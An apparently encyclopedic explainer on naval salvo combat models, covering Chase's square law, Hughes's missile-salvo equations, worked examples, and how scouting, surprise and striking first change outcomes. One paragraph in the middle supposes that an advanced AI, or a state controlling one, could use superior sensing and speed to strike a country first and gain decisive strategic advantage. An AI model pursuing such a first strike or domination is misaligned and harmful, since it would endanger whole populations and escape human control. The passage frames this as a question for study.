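# Salvo combat models and the advantage of detecting and striking first

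## Naval combat from gunfire to missile salvos

A salvo combat model is a small set of equations for battles in which each side launches missiles, torpedoes or aircraft in sudden pulses. A pulse counts as a *salvo* if its parts arrive so close together that the target has to deal with all of them at once. Wayne P. Hughes Jr., a US Navy captain who became a professor of operations research (the use of mathematics to study military and other practical decisions), worked out the standard version in the 1980s for ships armed with guided missiles. Its best-known result is that a fleet that finds its enemy and lands an effective salvo before the enemy has launched can beat a fleet of its own size, and sometimes a larger one.

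When fleets fought with big guns, they rarely got the chance to fire without being fired on, and numerical strength was the most important factor in the mathematical models of the time. The salvo model grew out of those models and is easiest to understand as a modification of them.

### Gunfire and the square law

Battleship guns fired a steady stream of shells, many of which missed, and gradually wore down a target's ability to fight. In a worked example on the naval weapons site NavWeaps, the stronger fleet sinks its first enemy ship after 14 minutes and its second after another 14. It loses one of its own ships at about 35 minutes, then sinks the remaining two enemy ships by the end of the hour without losing another. The weaker fleet does most of its damage early because each ship it loses leaves it with fewer guns firing.

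Lieutenant J. V. Chase put the value of concentrating fire into equations in 1902, while on the staff of the US Naval War College. Officers there were arguing about the subject, and Chase later complained that most of what they said amounted to "glittering generalities". He wanted numbers, and the College wanted a way to score its war games. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) sets out Chase's solution, in which a fleet's fighting strength is the product of the damage each ship deals, the damage each ship can take, and the square of the number of ships.

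Under steady fire, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its number of ships, because a larger fleet has more guns firing and each of its ships takes a smaller share of the enemy's fire. Both advantages grow each time an enemy ship stops firing. This *square law* holds when every ship can reach every enemy ship and crews shift their fire as soon as a target is out of the fight.

Chase's example shows how much a small advantage matters. Two fleets of eight identical ships would destroy each other completely. But if one side manoeuvres so that one enemy ship cannot fire for a while, its eight ships fight seven and destroy them with the equivalent of √(64 − 49), or nearly four, intact ships left. They then defeat the eighth ship and still have the equivalent of 3.74. Chase also applied the law to shipbuilding. A fleet with half as many ships needs each ship to be twice as strong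 in both attack and defence to match the larger fleet, and he doubted that a designer could make a ship twice as hard to kill as one half its size.

The Navy kept Chase's paper confidential until 1972. Around 1915, the Englishman F. W. Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov each rediscovered the square law, which usually goes by Lanchester's name. Hughes considered Chase's version more useful for naval purposes because it includes how much damage a ship can absorb.

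Commander Bradley Fiske reached the same result using arithmetic. He published tables of imaginary battles in "American Naval Policy", which won the US Naval Institute's essay prize in 1905, and learned only later that Chase had reached the result first. Fiske gave each force a number for its offensive power, which could represent ships or men and was meant to include the skill of their commanders. He assumed that in each round a force destroys enemy power equal to a tenth of its own remaining strength, which was about what naval leaders of the day expected of a battleship's fire.

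In his example of 1,000 against 500, the larger force destroys 100 in the first round and the smaller destroys 50, which leaves 950 against 400. The second round leaves 910 against 305. After six rounds the smaller force has nothing left, and the larger force has 841, a loss of 159. If both sides fire continuously instead of in rounds, the larger force has 866 left by Chase's formula.

### What happens when the pulses get bigger

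The difference between 841 and 866 is small and hardly mattered to Fiske's contemporaries, but its cause matters a great deal later. Under continuous fire, the weaker side's shooting dwindles from the first moment. In Fiske's rounds, both sides fire with the strength they had when the round began, so the weaker side always fires a full salvo before that round's damage takes effect. The larger the salvo, the more of its firepower the weaker side delivers before it is destroyed.

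The table below keeps the forces at 1,000 and 500 and changes only the salvo size. Hughes reports the first two results, and the other three come from applying Fiske's rule to bigger salvos.

| Value of one salvo, as a share of the firing side's remaining strength | What the larger force keeps of its 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Continuous fire | 866 |
| 10% | 841 |
| 25% | 805 |
| 50% | 750 |
| 100% | 500 |

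In the last row a single exchange ends the battle, and each side has destroyed 500. The larger force still wins because it has some units left, but with equal losses it no longer benefits from the square law. Half of its salvo was also wasted, because it had twice the striking power it needed. Hughes calls such a surplus *overkill*.

Firing first matters more when each salvo is more powerful. In Fiske's battle, a force of 1,000 fights a force of 500. If each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to 10% of the firing force's own, giving the smaller force one free salvo before the battle leaves the larger force with about 784 at the end instead of 841, and it still wins comfortably. At 100%, the free salvo cuts the larger force from 1,000 to 500, so the two forces are equal before the larger one has fired.

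Chase partly anticipated this. He noted that sudden destruction from any cause would disrupt his calculations, though least if it came near the end of a battle. The side with the weaker guns should therefore use the ram or the torpedo as early as it could. The ram was already becoming obsolete. The torpedo, which takes time to reach its target and then does all its damage at once, was an early example of a weapon that the square law does not fit.

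Aircraft carriers made such weapons the main armament of a fleet. Hughes counts the carrier as the fighting unit and its aircraft as shots, with the whole air wing forming one concentrated pulse. This sounds callous and ignores that a bomber can fly again, but losses were so heavy that he saw no need to refine it. In the five big carrier battles of the Pacific war, the Americans lost on average 40% of their aircraft and the Japanese 60%.

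He illustrates the effect with three carriers against two, assuming that one air wing can put one carrier out of action. If the three strike first, they knock out both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, only one of the three remains, and it cannot win. If both sides launch before either strike arrives, the three win but lose two carriers. Under continuous fire, they would have won and lost only about three-quarters of one ship.

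Range matters as well as striking power. Battleships had to close with the enemy to attack, so the enemy could usually fire back. The naval officer Brian Galvin, in a 1991 article for the Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, contrasts this "grind 'em down" style of battle with the concentrated pulse of a carrier strike. He argues that a force of battleships at Midway would have lost the advantage of surprise while coming within range. Once a fleet can strike from beyond the horizon, finding the enemy becomes as important as shooting at it, and an inferior force that finds the enemy first may win or at least even the odds.

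A missile salvo also arrives as a pulse, comes from a distance, and depends on someone having located the target. Defenders can stop some of the missiles before they arrive, as fighters and anti-aircraft guns did with bombers, whereas no crew could do this to a stream of shells. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) cites the French-built Exocet missiles used against British warships in the 1982 Falklands campaign as an example of the shift away from guns.

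A carrier's air wing in 1942 could put roughly one enemy carrier out of action, whereas Hughes asked what would happen if one missile ship could put several similar ships out of action with a single salvo. This had become conceivable partly because ships had grown more fragile. He writes that the case for armour collapsed after 1945 because navies expected to lose a ship to every atomic hit, and that interest in toughness did not return when the prospect of nuclear war receded.

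### Hughes and the publication of the model

Hughes was born in 1930 and served 30 years on active duty. According to the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association's *Wayne Hughes Jr* (2019), he joined the faculty of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, in 1979 and taught there for 33 years, five of them as a dean. He died in December 2019.

The model first appeared in Hughes's book *Fleet Tactics: Theory and Practice* (1986), in a chapter on modern missile combat. The book compares how fleets concentrated their power under sail, with big guns, with carriers and with missiles, and its most quoted advice is to "attack effectively first". His students at Monterey then took up the equations. *The fundamentals of salvo warfare* (Cares, 1990), a master's thesis that Hughes supervised, reduced the theory to three laws. The first is that salvo exchanges are separate events and so do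 not behave like continuous attrition.

Hughes wrote his October 1992 report for the Navy's ship-design centre at Carderock. Naval architects knew how to toughen a ship but had no way to compare the value of toughness with that of more missiles, better defences or more ships. Hughes thought that large computer simulations could not settle this, since they need facts about the enemy and the battle that nobody has in advance. He preferred a model small enough for its user to see why it gives a particular answer. Hughes (1995) published a shorter account of the method, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, in the journal *Naval Research Logistics*. Wills (2022) identifies that paper as the first full published statement of the equations and describes them as a standard way to understand cruise missile combat.

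*Fleet Tactics* went through two more editions, in 2000 and 2018, the last with Rear Admiral Robert Girrier as co-author. Andrew Livsey (2018), reviewing it for *The Naval Review*, admired the model for being just detailed enough to be useful, but regretted that the book still has almost nothing on submarines. The model also leaves them out, since it describes fights on and above the surface, and Galvin warns against applying it to the hunt for submarines.

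### The basic terms

Hughes measures success in ships *out of action*, meaning unable to fight for the rest of the battle, whether or not they sink. Sinking a warship takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance as putting her out of action, so by this measure a first strike needs far fewer hits to be decisive. During a battle, a commander wants to make the enemy's ships harmless, after which he can sink them without risk. Sinking them matters to the longer war because a yard can repair a damaged ship and return her to service.

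The model depends mainly on three properties of a ship. *Striking power* is the number of well-aimed missiles it sends in one salvo, meaning missiles that will hit if the target does nothing to stop them. *Defensive power* is the number of well-aimed incoming missiles it can stop in one salvo. *Staying power* is the number of hits needed to put it out of action. For example, a wooden boat with eight missiles may have great striking power but a staying power of only one hit.

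*Scouting* covers everything a fleet does to find, track and identify enemy ships well enough to aim at them. A radar contact is not enough if it might be a tanker. Without scouting, a fleet cannot use its striking power, however much it has.

A *first effective strike* is one that does serious damage before the enemy has launched its own. A salvo that the defences stop, or that goes to the wrong place, is not effective, and it uses up missiles and may reveal where they came from. An effective strike may still leave the enemy able to reply, but more weakly.

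An advanced AI might be far better than human staffs at finding the enemy and acting first, since both tasks depend on information and speed. At sea, doing so can win a battle. The larger question is whether better sensing and faster decisions could let such an AI, or a state that controls one, strike the same kind of opening blow against a whole country and gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to achieve complete domination over all rivals.

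## How the salvo equations work

Hughes's equations give the number of ships each fleet loses when both fire one salvo. For either fleet, the calculation starts with the well-aimed missiles coming towards it and subtracts the ones its defences can stop. The rest are hits. Dividing them by the number of hits that put one ship out of action gives the ships lost. For two fleets, A and B:

ΔA = (βB − a3A) / a1

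ΔB = (αA − b3B) / b1

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ships | A | B |
| Striking power: well-aimed missiles one ship sends in a salvo | α | β |
| Defensive power: well-aimed incoming missiles one ship can stop | a3 | b3 |
| Staying power: hits that put one ship out of action | a1 | b1 |
| Ships lost to the enemy's salvo | ΔA | ΔB |

In the equation for A's losses, βB is the number of well-aimed missiles that B's fleet fires, and a3A is the number that A's fleet can stop. Each equation subtracts one side's defence from the other's attack, so a ship's fighting value depends on the enemy it meets. A ship with eight missiles does no damage to one that can stop eight, but may wreck several that can stop none.

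A fleet cannot lose fewer than zero ships or more ships than it has. Kesler, Lucas and Sanchez write these limits into the equations in *A Data Farming Analysis of a Simulation of Armstrong's Stochastic Salvo Model* (2019). Without the limits, the equations can give a negative loss, which means that the defenders could have stopped more missiles than the enemy fired, or a loss larger than the fleet, which means overkill. Hughes thought both surpluses were worth knowing because they provide a margin against mistakes and bad luck. Overkill also roughly indicates how many of the disabled ships will sink.

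### Six ships against six

In *Distributed Maritime Operations*, retired US Navy captain Anthony Cowden works through a battle between two identical fleets of six ships. Each ship carries eight anti-ship missiles, all well aimed, and can stop six incoming missiles: two with its own surface-to-air missiles, two with a close-in weapon system, one by electronic jamming and one with decoys.

Cowden estimates a ship's staying power with a rule of thumb based on the cube root of its displacement. By this rule, two 1,000-pound bombs put an 8,000-ton ship out of action. With modern explosives, the same damage takes 1,320 pounds of warhead, or 2.64 missiles with 500-pound warheads.

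Each fleet therefore fires 48 missiles and stops 36 of the 48 fired at it. The remaining 12 hit, and 12 divided by 2.64 is 4.55, so each side loses the equivalent of 4.55 of its six ships. The exchange is simultaneous, meaning that both fleets launch before either is hit. If one salvo landed before the other fleet had launched, the losses would be very unequal.

The figure of 4.55 ships lost measures lost fighting ability, because Hughes assumes that a ship loses fighting ability in proportion to the hits it takes. If the 12 hits fall evenly on the six ships, each takes two of the 2.64 hits needed to disable it and loses about 76% of its fighting ability. Together they lose as much as 4.55 whole ships, but as Cowden points out, every ship would be damaged and none would be out of action. A real ship, however, might lose its radar to the first hit and be useless, or go on firing after the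 third.

Cowden also calls staying power probably the most controversial number in the calculation, and invites readers to use their own value. If two hits were enough to disable a ship, for example, the same 12 hits would put the whole fleet out of action.

### What the equations assume

Hughes assumes that an attacker spreads his missiles evenly over all the enemy's ships. He thought no commander would have the knowledge and control to do much better, though he did not think this was the best way to attack. The assumption can change the result. Suppose that each of Cowden's ships has six missiles instead of eight, and that each ship can defend only itself. If the attacker spreads his 36 missiles evenly, the defenders can stop them all. If he aims all 36 at four ships, those four can stop only 24, and the other 12 are enough to put all four out of action. If the ships can defend one another,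 aiming at four of them gains nothing.

The defences in the model stop every missile until they run out of capacity, and then every further missile hits. Real defences sometimes miss. If they missed one missile in ten, three or four missiles from a salvo of 36 would hit a fleet that stopped them all in the model.

In the equations, all the ships on one side are alike, and two of them have exactly twice the striking and defensive power of one. In practice, two ships may fire at the same target without knowing it. Hughes suggests that an analyst with battle data use the observed multiplier, such as 1.7 if two ships together score only 1.7 times as many hits as one.

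The equations also assume that both fleets are within range of each other, and the basic version assumes that both know where to aim and have their defences ready. These assumptions exclude some of the most one-sided battles. Hughes notes that a ship is unassailable in the open ocean if its missiles outrange the enemy's and it can reliably track every approaching enemy, for as long as its mission lets it keep its distance.

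### Why small changes matter so much

The table below keeps everything in Cowden's example the same except the number of missiles per ship.

| Missiles per ship | Fired by each fleet | Stopped | Hits | Ships lost by each side, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 42 | 36 | 6 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 54 | 36 | 18 | 6 (all) |

With three more missiles per ship, both fleets go from losing no ships to losing all of them. The number of hits is the small difference between two larger numbers, the missiles fired and the missiles stopped, so a modest change in either can change the number of hits several times over. Against a ship that can stop six missiles, firing nine instead of eight raises the number fired by an eighth and the number of hits by half. Small errors in estimating a ship's defenses have a similar effect. An intelligence officer who thinks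 an enemy ship can stop six missiles when it can stop seven will predict twice the actual damage from an eight-missile salvo.

Hughes uses the word *instability* for conditions in which the side with the greater fighting potential no longer wins reliably. Adding a seventh ship to fleet A shows how this happens. With eight missiles per ship, A fires 56 and B stops 36, leaving 20 hits, more than enough to disable all six of B's ships. B fires 48 and A stops 42, so six missiles hit and disable the equivalent of 2.27 ships. The exchange was even before A gained the extra ship, but now A disables B's whole fleet and keeps the equivalent of nearly five ships.

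If each ship fires 11 missiles, A's extra ship gives it no advantage in an exchange of salvos. B's six ships fire 66 missiles, and A's seven ships stop 42. The other 24 are enough to disable all seven. A's salvo destroys B's fleet as before, so neither side has any working ships left, even though A started with the stronger fleet.

Instability grows as the number of hits in a salvo rises relative to the number the target fleet can absorb. In his 1995 paper, Hughes named weak staying power as the likely root cause wherever instability appears. In the six-against-six example, the other side loses 2.27 more ships for each extra missile per ship, until it has none left. If every ship could take twice as many hits, it would lose 1.14 ships for each extra missile per ship, and a nine-missile exchange would leave each fleet with 2.6 ships instead of none. Adding ships also increases the number of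 hits a fleet can absorb.

The salvo equations are poor at forecasting particular battles because their results are so sensitive to inputs that nobody knows exactly. They are better at showing which conditions would make a battle one-sided. In *When Is Model Complexity Too Much?*, Lucas and McGunnigle (2003) compared the equations with the Joint Warfighting System, a large and complex simulation, and concluded that analysts do best with a family of tools.

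### Comparing the losses

To say who came off better in an exchange, Hughes compares the fraction of its force that each side lost. He divides B's fraction by A's and calls the result the *fractional exchange ratio*:

FER = (ΔB/B) / (ΔA/A)

If the fraction of its fleet that B loses, divided by the fraction that A loses, is above 1, A is winning, meaning it will have ships left when B has none. If the ratio is below 1, B is winning. Suppose A's six ships carry eight missiles each and B's six carry seven each. B loses 4.55 ships, or 76% of its fleet, and A loses 2.27, or 38%, so the ratio is 2.

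Hughes intended the ratio for forces of equal cost, because he was comparing ship designs. Fractional losses suit this purpose better than raw counts, because losing three ships wipes out a fleet of three but only a tenth of a fleet of thirty.

The ratio becomes unreliable when overkill occurs. In the battle of seven ships against six with 11 missiles each, the equations without their limits give losses of 259% for B and 130% for A. The ratio is about 2, as in the battle where A kept most of its fleet, but here both fleets are out of action. As Kesler and colleagues put it, one side can have a decisive advantage by this measure while both suffer annihilation. Capping the losses at 100% gives a ratio of 1, which is closer to the truth but doesn't show that B's ships took far more damage and are more likely to sink.

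Surplus defence is also a problem for the ratio. If A stops every missile, its loss is zero and the ratio is infinite, whether B lost one ship or all of them. If neither side loses anything, the ratio is undefined.

### The advantage of numbers

Hughes found that the number of ships was consistently worth more than any other attribute. Under Chase's rule for gunfire, a side with half as many ships needs each of them to have twice the striking power and twice the staying power to match the other side. With missiles, each ship also needs twice the defensive power.

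Sakellariou (1993), in *The Effect of Staying Power on Offensive and Defensive Power*, a master's thesis that Hughes supervised, sets out the proof. The sides are equal when each loses the same fraction of its fleet, so that the fractional exchange ratio is 1. Putting the salvo equations into the ratio gives:

(αA − b3B)(a1A) = (βB − a3A)(b1B)

Now let A have twice as many ships, so A = 2B. Dividing both sides by B² leaves:

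(2α − b3)(2a1) = (β − 2a3)(b1)

If each of B's ships is twice as good in every respect, then β = 2α, b3 = 2a3 and b1 = 2a1. Both sides of the equation become (2α − 2a3)(2a1), and the fleets are equal.

Cowden's ships show what happens if B improves only some of the three. When six of them face three ships that can each fire 16 missiles, stop 12 and take 5.28 hits, both fleets lose 76%. If B's three ships have the 16 missiles but only ordinary defences and staying power, A's salvo scores 30 hits on a fleet that eight can disable. Doubling their defences as well cuts the hits to 12, which is still enough to disable the fleet. B draws level only when it also doubles its staying power. Sakellariou notes that other combinations would give parity too, such as less striking power with better defences, but B still has to make up for having fewer ships.

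The number of ships matters so much because an extra ship adds to a fleet's total missiles, defences and staying power, while better missiles, better defences or a tougher hull each improve only one of these totals.

The equations contain no prices, so this does not prove that two small ships are a better purchase than one large ship. The equations do set a standard for the large ship, and the staying-power requirement is hard to meet, as Chase suspected. Under the cube-root rule that Cowden uses, a ship must displace eight times as much to take twice as many hits. Similarly, Richard Humphrey's 1990 study of warship damage, which Hughes summarises, found that larger ships took more bombs and torpedoes to disable than small ones, but far fewer than their extra size would suggest.

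### No fixed order among the other attributes

Hughes also hoped to rank striking power, defensive power and staying power, but could not. He tried many combinations and found that the best choice depended on all the other values on both sides. In a 1991 thesis, Lieutenant Aristomenis Lalis used tables of results for many circumstances to look for a pattern, but did not find one.

The six-against-six example shows why. If each of A's ships can stop one more missile, A saves 2.27 ships, more than a third of its fleet, when the enemy has eight missiles per ship. A saves none when the enemy has six missiles per ship, because its defences were already sufficient, and none when the enemy has 12, because even the better defences let through enough missiles to destroy the whole fleet.

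Later studies did find rankings, but only over limited ranges. Haug (2004), in *Using Hughes' Salvo Model to Examine Ship Characteristics in Surface Warfare*, simulated 120 cases of three-salvo battles, giving one side one small advantage at a time. One more ship, or one more missile per ship, mainly increased the enemy's losses. The ability to stop one more missile mainly kept the side's own ships in action, and the ability to take one more hit had the same effect to a lesser degree.

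The equations explain that last difference. In Cowden's battle, the loss falls from 4.55 ships to 2.27 if each ship can stop one more missile, and to 3.30 if each can withstand one more hit. Haug concluded that defence is especially useful when forces are closely matched, but warned that values outside the narrow range he used would probably lead to very different conclusions.

Kesler and colleagues ran a version of the model that includes chance, simulating 50,000 battles for each of 5,120 combinations of inputs. The attacker's missiles per ship had the largest effect on the defender's losses. One more missile per ship increased the defender's losses by 2.8 ships on average, compared with 0.6 for one more attacking ship.

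This is consistent with Hughes's result on numbers because the two changes differ greatly in size. The fleets had between 9 and 18 ships, so one more missile on every ship added at least nine missiles to the salvo, while one more ship added between two and four. The count also covers only the losses the attacker inflicts, not the extra ship's contribution to the attacker's own defence.

Sakellariou worked out how much defensive power a ship can give up in return for staying power. For fleets of equal size, if f is the fraction of the fleet lost, the salvo equation becomes:

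a3 = β − f × a1

Being able to take more hits helps a fleet most when its losses are heavy. If each ship can take one more hit, each can stop f fewer missiles and the fleet will still lose the same fraction f of its ships. In Cowden's battle f is 0.76, so being able to take one more hit makes up for stopping about three-quarters of a missile less. If the fleet were losing only a tenth of its ships, it would make up for only a tenth of a missile.

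Hughes considered staying power the part of a ship's design that depends least on the circumstances of the battle, including bad tactics. If the crew does not switch on a defensive missile system in time, the system is useless, but the hull is still as strong as it was built to be. The salvo equations understate the value of staying power because they leave out mines and torpedoes, which it also protects against.

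### Three levels of lethality

Armstrong (2003), in *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models*, brought some order to these results by sorting battles according to how the ships' attack compares with their ability to survive. He continued each battle until one side had no ships left, or until neither could hurt the other. If both sides have the same type of ship, the rule is simple:

- In *low-lethality* combat, a ship fires no more missiles than one enemy ship can stop.
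- In *moderate-lethality* combat, it fires enough to get some through, but too few to put one enemy ship out of action.
- In *high-lethality* combat, it can put at least one enemy ship out of action with a single salvo.

Each of Cowden's ships can stop six missiles and take 2.64 hits, so lethality is low up to six missiles per ship, high from 8.64, and intermediate in between. The earlier table covered all three levels because it went from six to nine missiles.

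When the two sides have different ships, Armstrong's conditions classify lethality as low if αβ is at most a3b3, high if αβ is at least (a1 + a3)(b1 + b3), and moderate in between. These conditions don't depend on the number of ships, so a commander can work out the lethality of a match-up between two types of ship before deciding how many to send.

In Armstrong's main example, A has six ships, each able to stop eight missiles and take four hits. B's ships are half as good in every respect, and Armstrong varies the number B sends. The values in the table follow from his conditions.

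| Result | Low lethality (A's ships fire 4, B's fire 2) | Moderate (10 and 5) | High (18 and 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B destroyed, A unharmed | up to 5 B ships | up to 9 | up to 5 |
| B destroyed, A damaged | never | 10–11 | 6–7 |
| Neither side loses anything | 6–24 | never | never |
| Both destroyed | never | 12 | 8–18 |
| A destroyed, B damaged | never | 13–14 | 19–26 |
| A destroyed, B unharmed | 25 or more | 15 or more | 27 or more |

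When lethality is moderate, battles work much as they did with guns. B's prospects improve gradually as it sends more ships, and the fleets are equal only when B sends 12.

When lethality is low, the fleets instead reach a stalemate if B has between six and 24 ships. With fewer than six, B loses its fleet. With 25, some of B's missiles get through A's defences, so A can stop fewer missiles with each salvo and eventually loses every ship. Extra ships help B only if they take its fleet across one of these thresholds.

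Under high lethality, both sides are destroyed when A's opponent has between 8 and 18 ships. A fleet of eight is well below the 12 that would match A's strength, but it can still destroy all of A's ships while losing all of its own. Hughes had found the same effect in his own examples, and Armstrong calls it a successful "suicide attack" by the weaker side.

Hughes could not rank the other attributes because their roles change with the level of lethality. According to Armstrong, when lethality is low, better defences help a fleet avoid defeat and more striking power lets it win, but staying power does not affect the final result. When lethality is high, striking power prevents outright defeat, since a fleet that is going to be destroyed can still destroy its enemy. Defensive and staying power then help it finish with ships left. At intermediate levels, all three attributes matter, as does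 the number of ships.

Armstrong gives an example of a weaker navy that wins a campaign without having the advantage in any battle. The stronger navy, A, has 21 ships. Each carries 18 missiles, can stop eight incoming missiles, and is put out of action by four hits. The weaker navy, B, has 19 ships. Each carries 14 missiles, can stop six, and is put out of action by three hits. They fight three battles, each with seven of A's ships against six of B's, and both fleets are wiped out each time. A has then lost all 21 ships, while B still has the one it held in reserve.

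B has no margin for error in this example, because in each battle it scores 28 hits, exactly enough to disable A's seven ships. The outcome also depends on A sending far more ships than it needs. A's salvo scores 90 hits when 18 would disable B's fleet, and three ships could have scored those 18. If A had sent three ships to each battle instead of seven, it would have destroyed the same 18 enemy ships, lost nine of its own and had 12 left to face B's last one.

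## How striking first, scouting and surprise change the result

In most of the battles described so far, both fleets launch before either takes a hit. The basic salvo equations cover only that case because they don't include time. To model one side firing first, an analyst applies them twice, first to the opening salvo and then to the reply from any ships that can still fight. Armstrong later built a version of the model for such sequences, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the effect of striking first.

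### Three carriers against two

In Hughes's example, three carriers fight two, and each air wing can disable one carrier. Whichever side strikes first wins. If the smaller force strikes first, it disables two of the three opposing carriers, and the remaining carrier still loses. If that carrier strikes next, it disables one opponent, and the other then disables it. If both sides instead launch their next strikes together, it disables one opponent but is disabled in the same exchange.

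In a battle with only five carriers, Hughes counts a four-carrier difference between striking first and being struck first. The larger force is three carriers ahead after the opening strike if it strikes first, and one behind if it is struck first. He adds that every carrier commander's main aim was to land a strike that left the enemy too weak to reply.

He does not say how small a force can be and still win by striking first, but the answer follows from his assumption that each air wing puts one carrier out of action. Suppose the smaller force gets one free strike and the two sides then exchange strikes. The free strike puts as many enemy carriers out of action as the smaller force has, so the smaller force enters the exchange ahead if it began with more than half the enemy's number. A force of two carriers against four would face two after its free strike, and the exchange would put all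 the remaining carriers on both sides out of action.

The smaller force needs a higher proportion, about 62% of the larger force's original number, if the larger force's survivors make the next strike alone and the sides then take turns. Two carriers are enough against three, but three are not enough against five.

### The six-ship battle with one side firing first

When Cowden's two fleets of six ships, A and B, exchange salvos, each loses the equivalent of 4.55 ships. If B's missiles arrive before A has launched, A still loses 4.55 ships but has only 1.45 left to reply. Those can send 11.6 missiles, and B's six undamaged ships can stop 36, so B loses nothing.

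The fleets are identical and each fires once, so the whole difference in the result comes from which one fires first. B could stop 24 more missiles than A can send.

Preventing a damaging reply can take much less than destroying everything that could launch one. A can still shoot after B's strike, but it needs more than 36 missiles to score a single hit, and that takes more than four and a half working ships. B is therefore safe from the reply once it has disabled one and a half of A's six ships, which it could do with 40 of its 48 missiles.

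This result depends heavily on the assumption that a ship loses fighting ability in proportion to the hits it takes. If the 12 hits were spread evenly and all six damaged ships could still launch all the missiles they carried, A would fire 48 missiles back and B would lose 4.55 ships too, the same number as if it had not fired first.

B may also be unable to finish the battle. Cowden notes that ships can often replenish their short-range defences before another salvo, but cannot quickly reload anti-ship missiles at sea. B has fired all its missiles, so it needs another weapon to attack A's surviving ships. Cowden still sees little reason to hold missiles back, because it often takes the whole salvo to get past the defences. If B had kept half its missiles for later, A would have stopped all 24 that it fired.

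### Adding scouting and alertness to the equations

Firing first is only possible for a fleet that knows where to aim. In the carrier equations, Hughes made scouting all or nothing: a side either found the enemy and launched, or it did not. For missile combat he allowed for everything in between, with one number for the attacker's knowledge and another for the defender's readiness:

ΔA = (σβB − δa3A) / a1

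*Scouting effectiveness*, σ, is the share of its striking power that B can use, given what it knows about A. If B has located only some of A's ships, or its tracks are out of date, B wastes or never fires part of its salvo. *Alertness*, δ, is the share of A's defensive power that is ready when the missiles arrive. Both run from 0 to 1. The equation for B's losses has the same form but uses A's scouting effectiveness and B's alertness.

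Cowden's example leaves these terms out because it assumes that both fleets detect each other at their missiles' full range. A reader of Cowden's article suggested that it might be time for a "Scouting Equation", but Hughes had already put the terms into his model in 1992.

Poor scouting has a disproportionate effect on losses because σ reduces the salvo before the missiles that the defenders stop are subtracted. In the six-ship battle, if B can use only 90% of its striking power, about 43 missiles head for A instead of 48, and A's losses fall from 4.55 ships to 2.73. At 75%, B sends 36 missiles and A stops them all, so A loses no ships even if B fires first.

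A small lapse in alertness harms the defender just as much. If B's scouting is perfect and 90% of A's defences are ready, A loses 5.91 of its six ships. If slightly fewer are ready, it loses all six. If none are ready, 48 missiles hit A's fleet, when 16 would be enough to disable it. Hughes writes that a surprise attack in salvo warfare is "likely to be fatal".

He writes that a fleet can be unready because of the enemy's stealth or deception, confusion over whether it has found every enemy ship, or its own radio and radar silence. A fleet that switches off its radars is harder to find, which lowers the enemy's σ, but it may see incoming missiles too late, which lowers its own δ.

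Neither number determines which side fires first. A fleet may have excellent information and still launch second, or launch first on a poor estimate of the enemy's position. How one side detects the other first is a separate problem with its own timing.

### How many ships a disarming strike needs

A strike disarms A if it puts every one of A's ships out of action, so that ΔA is at least equal to A. Hughes does not give a general condition for this, but it follows from his equation in three lines:

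(σβB − δa3A) / a1 ≥ A

σβB ≥ (a1 + δa3)A

B/A ≥ (a1 + δa3) / (σβ)

The top of the last fraction, a1 + δa3, is the number of well-aimed missiles needed to disable one of A's ships, which is the number the ship can absorb plus the number its defences stop. The bottom, σβ, is the number of missiles that each of B's ships can put on target. The fraction therefore gives the number of B's ships needed to disable each of A's.

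With Cowden's values, each of A's ships can stop six missiles and take 2.64 hits, so it takes 8.64 missiles to put an alert ship out of action. Each of B's ships fires eight. With perfect scouting, B needs 8.64/8, or 1.08, ships for each of A's. If A is completely surprised, its ships stop no missiles, and B needs only 2.64/8, or 0.33. If A is alert and B's scouting is half effective, each of B's ships puts only four missiles on target, and B needs 2.16.

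The table applies the condition to a fleet of six ships. The last column gives a less demanding standard, the number of ships B needs to take no damage from the reply. This assumes B's defences are ready by then and A's survivors can aim all their remaining missiles.

| Striking power B can use (σ) | A's defences ready (δ) | Ratio B/A needed to disarm A | B's ships needed to disarm six | B's ships needed to take no damage |
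|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.08 | 7 | 6 |
| All | Half | 0.71 | 5 | 4 |
| All | None | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | All | 2.16 | 13 | 8 |
| Half | Half | 1.41 | 9 | 6 |
| Half | None | 0.66 | 4 | 3 |

The number of ships needed to disarm the same six opponents rises from two under the best of these conditions to 13 under the worst, although the ships themselves do not change. In the fourth row, striking first does not help protect B. Its eight ships can stop all 48 of A's missiles whether or not they have fired. Only half of their own salvo is well aimed, and A's defences can stop all 32 of those missiles because they have the capacity to stop 36.

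Surprise can also turn a battle into high-lethality combat. For equal fleets with perfect scouting, the condition for this is β ≥ a1 + δa3. Against an alert enemy, this is Armstrong's threshold, which Cowden's ships just miss. If the enemy is surprised, the threshold drops to 2.64, and their eight missiles are about three times that.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. Armstrong (2007) notes in *Effective attacks in the salvo combat model* that a force of "adequate" size appears certain to succeed in the model without chance, but not when chance is included.

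For example, the two ships that surprise six have 16 missiles and need 15.84 hits, so every missile must work. Even then, 16 missiles cannot be divided evenly among six ships. At best, four ships take three hits each and the other two take two each, which leaves those two with about a quarter of their fighting ability. The strike therefore does not quite disarm the enemy, which could fire back about four missiles, though the attackers should be able to stop them.

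### Striking first and losing

A fleet can strike first and still lose more ships than its opponent. Suppose that five of Cowden's ships have perfect scouting and strike six alert ones. They fire 40 missiles, the defenders stop 36, and the other four disable 1.5 ships. The remaining 4.5 ships reply with about 36 missiles. Five ships can stop only 30, so six missiles hit and disable 2.2 ships. The side that struck first has 2.8 ships left and its opponent has 4.5.

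The side with five ships was still right to fire first, because in a simultaneous exchange it would have lost all five while inflicting the same loss of 1.5 ships. Firing first greatly reduced its losses but did not reverse the result.

Cowden considers a fleet of six ships that has split into two halves, one of which finds the enemy's whole fleet of six and fires first. Firing first makes no difference here, because the three ships fire 24 missiles and the enemy can stop 36. The six undamaged enemy ships then fire 48 missiles at the three, which can stop only 18. The other 30 hit, enough to disable 11 ships.

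Striking first decides a battle only if the salvo is large enough to get through the defences and does enough damage for the attacker's own defences to handle the reply. In this example, an attacker needs six ships to achieve this against six alert ships. An attacker with five comes fairly close, but one with three cannot do it.

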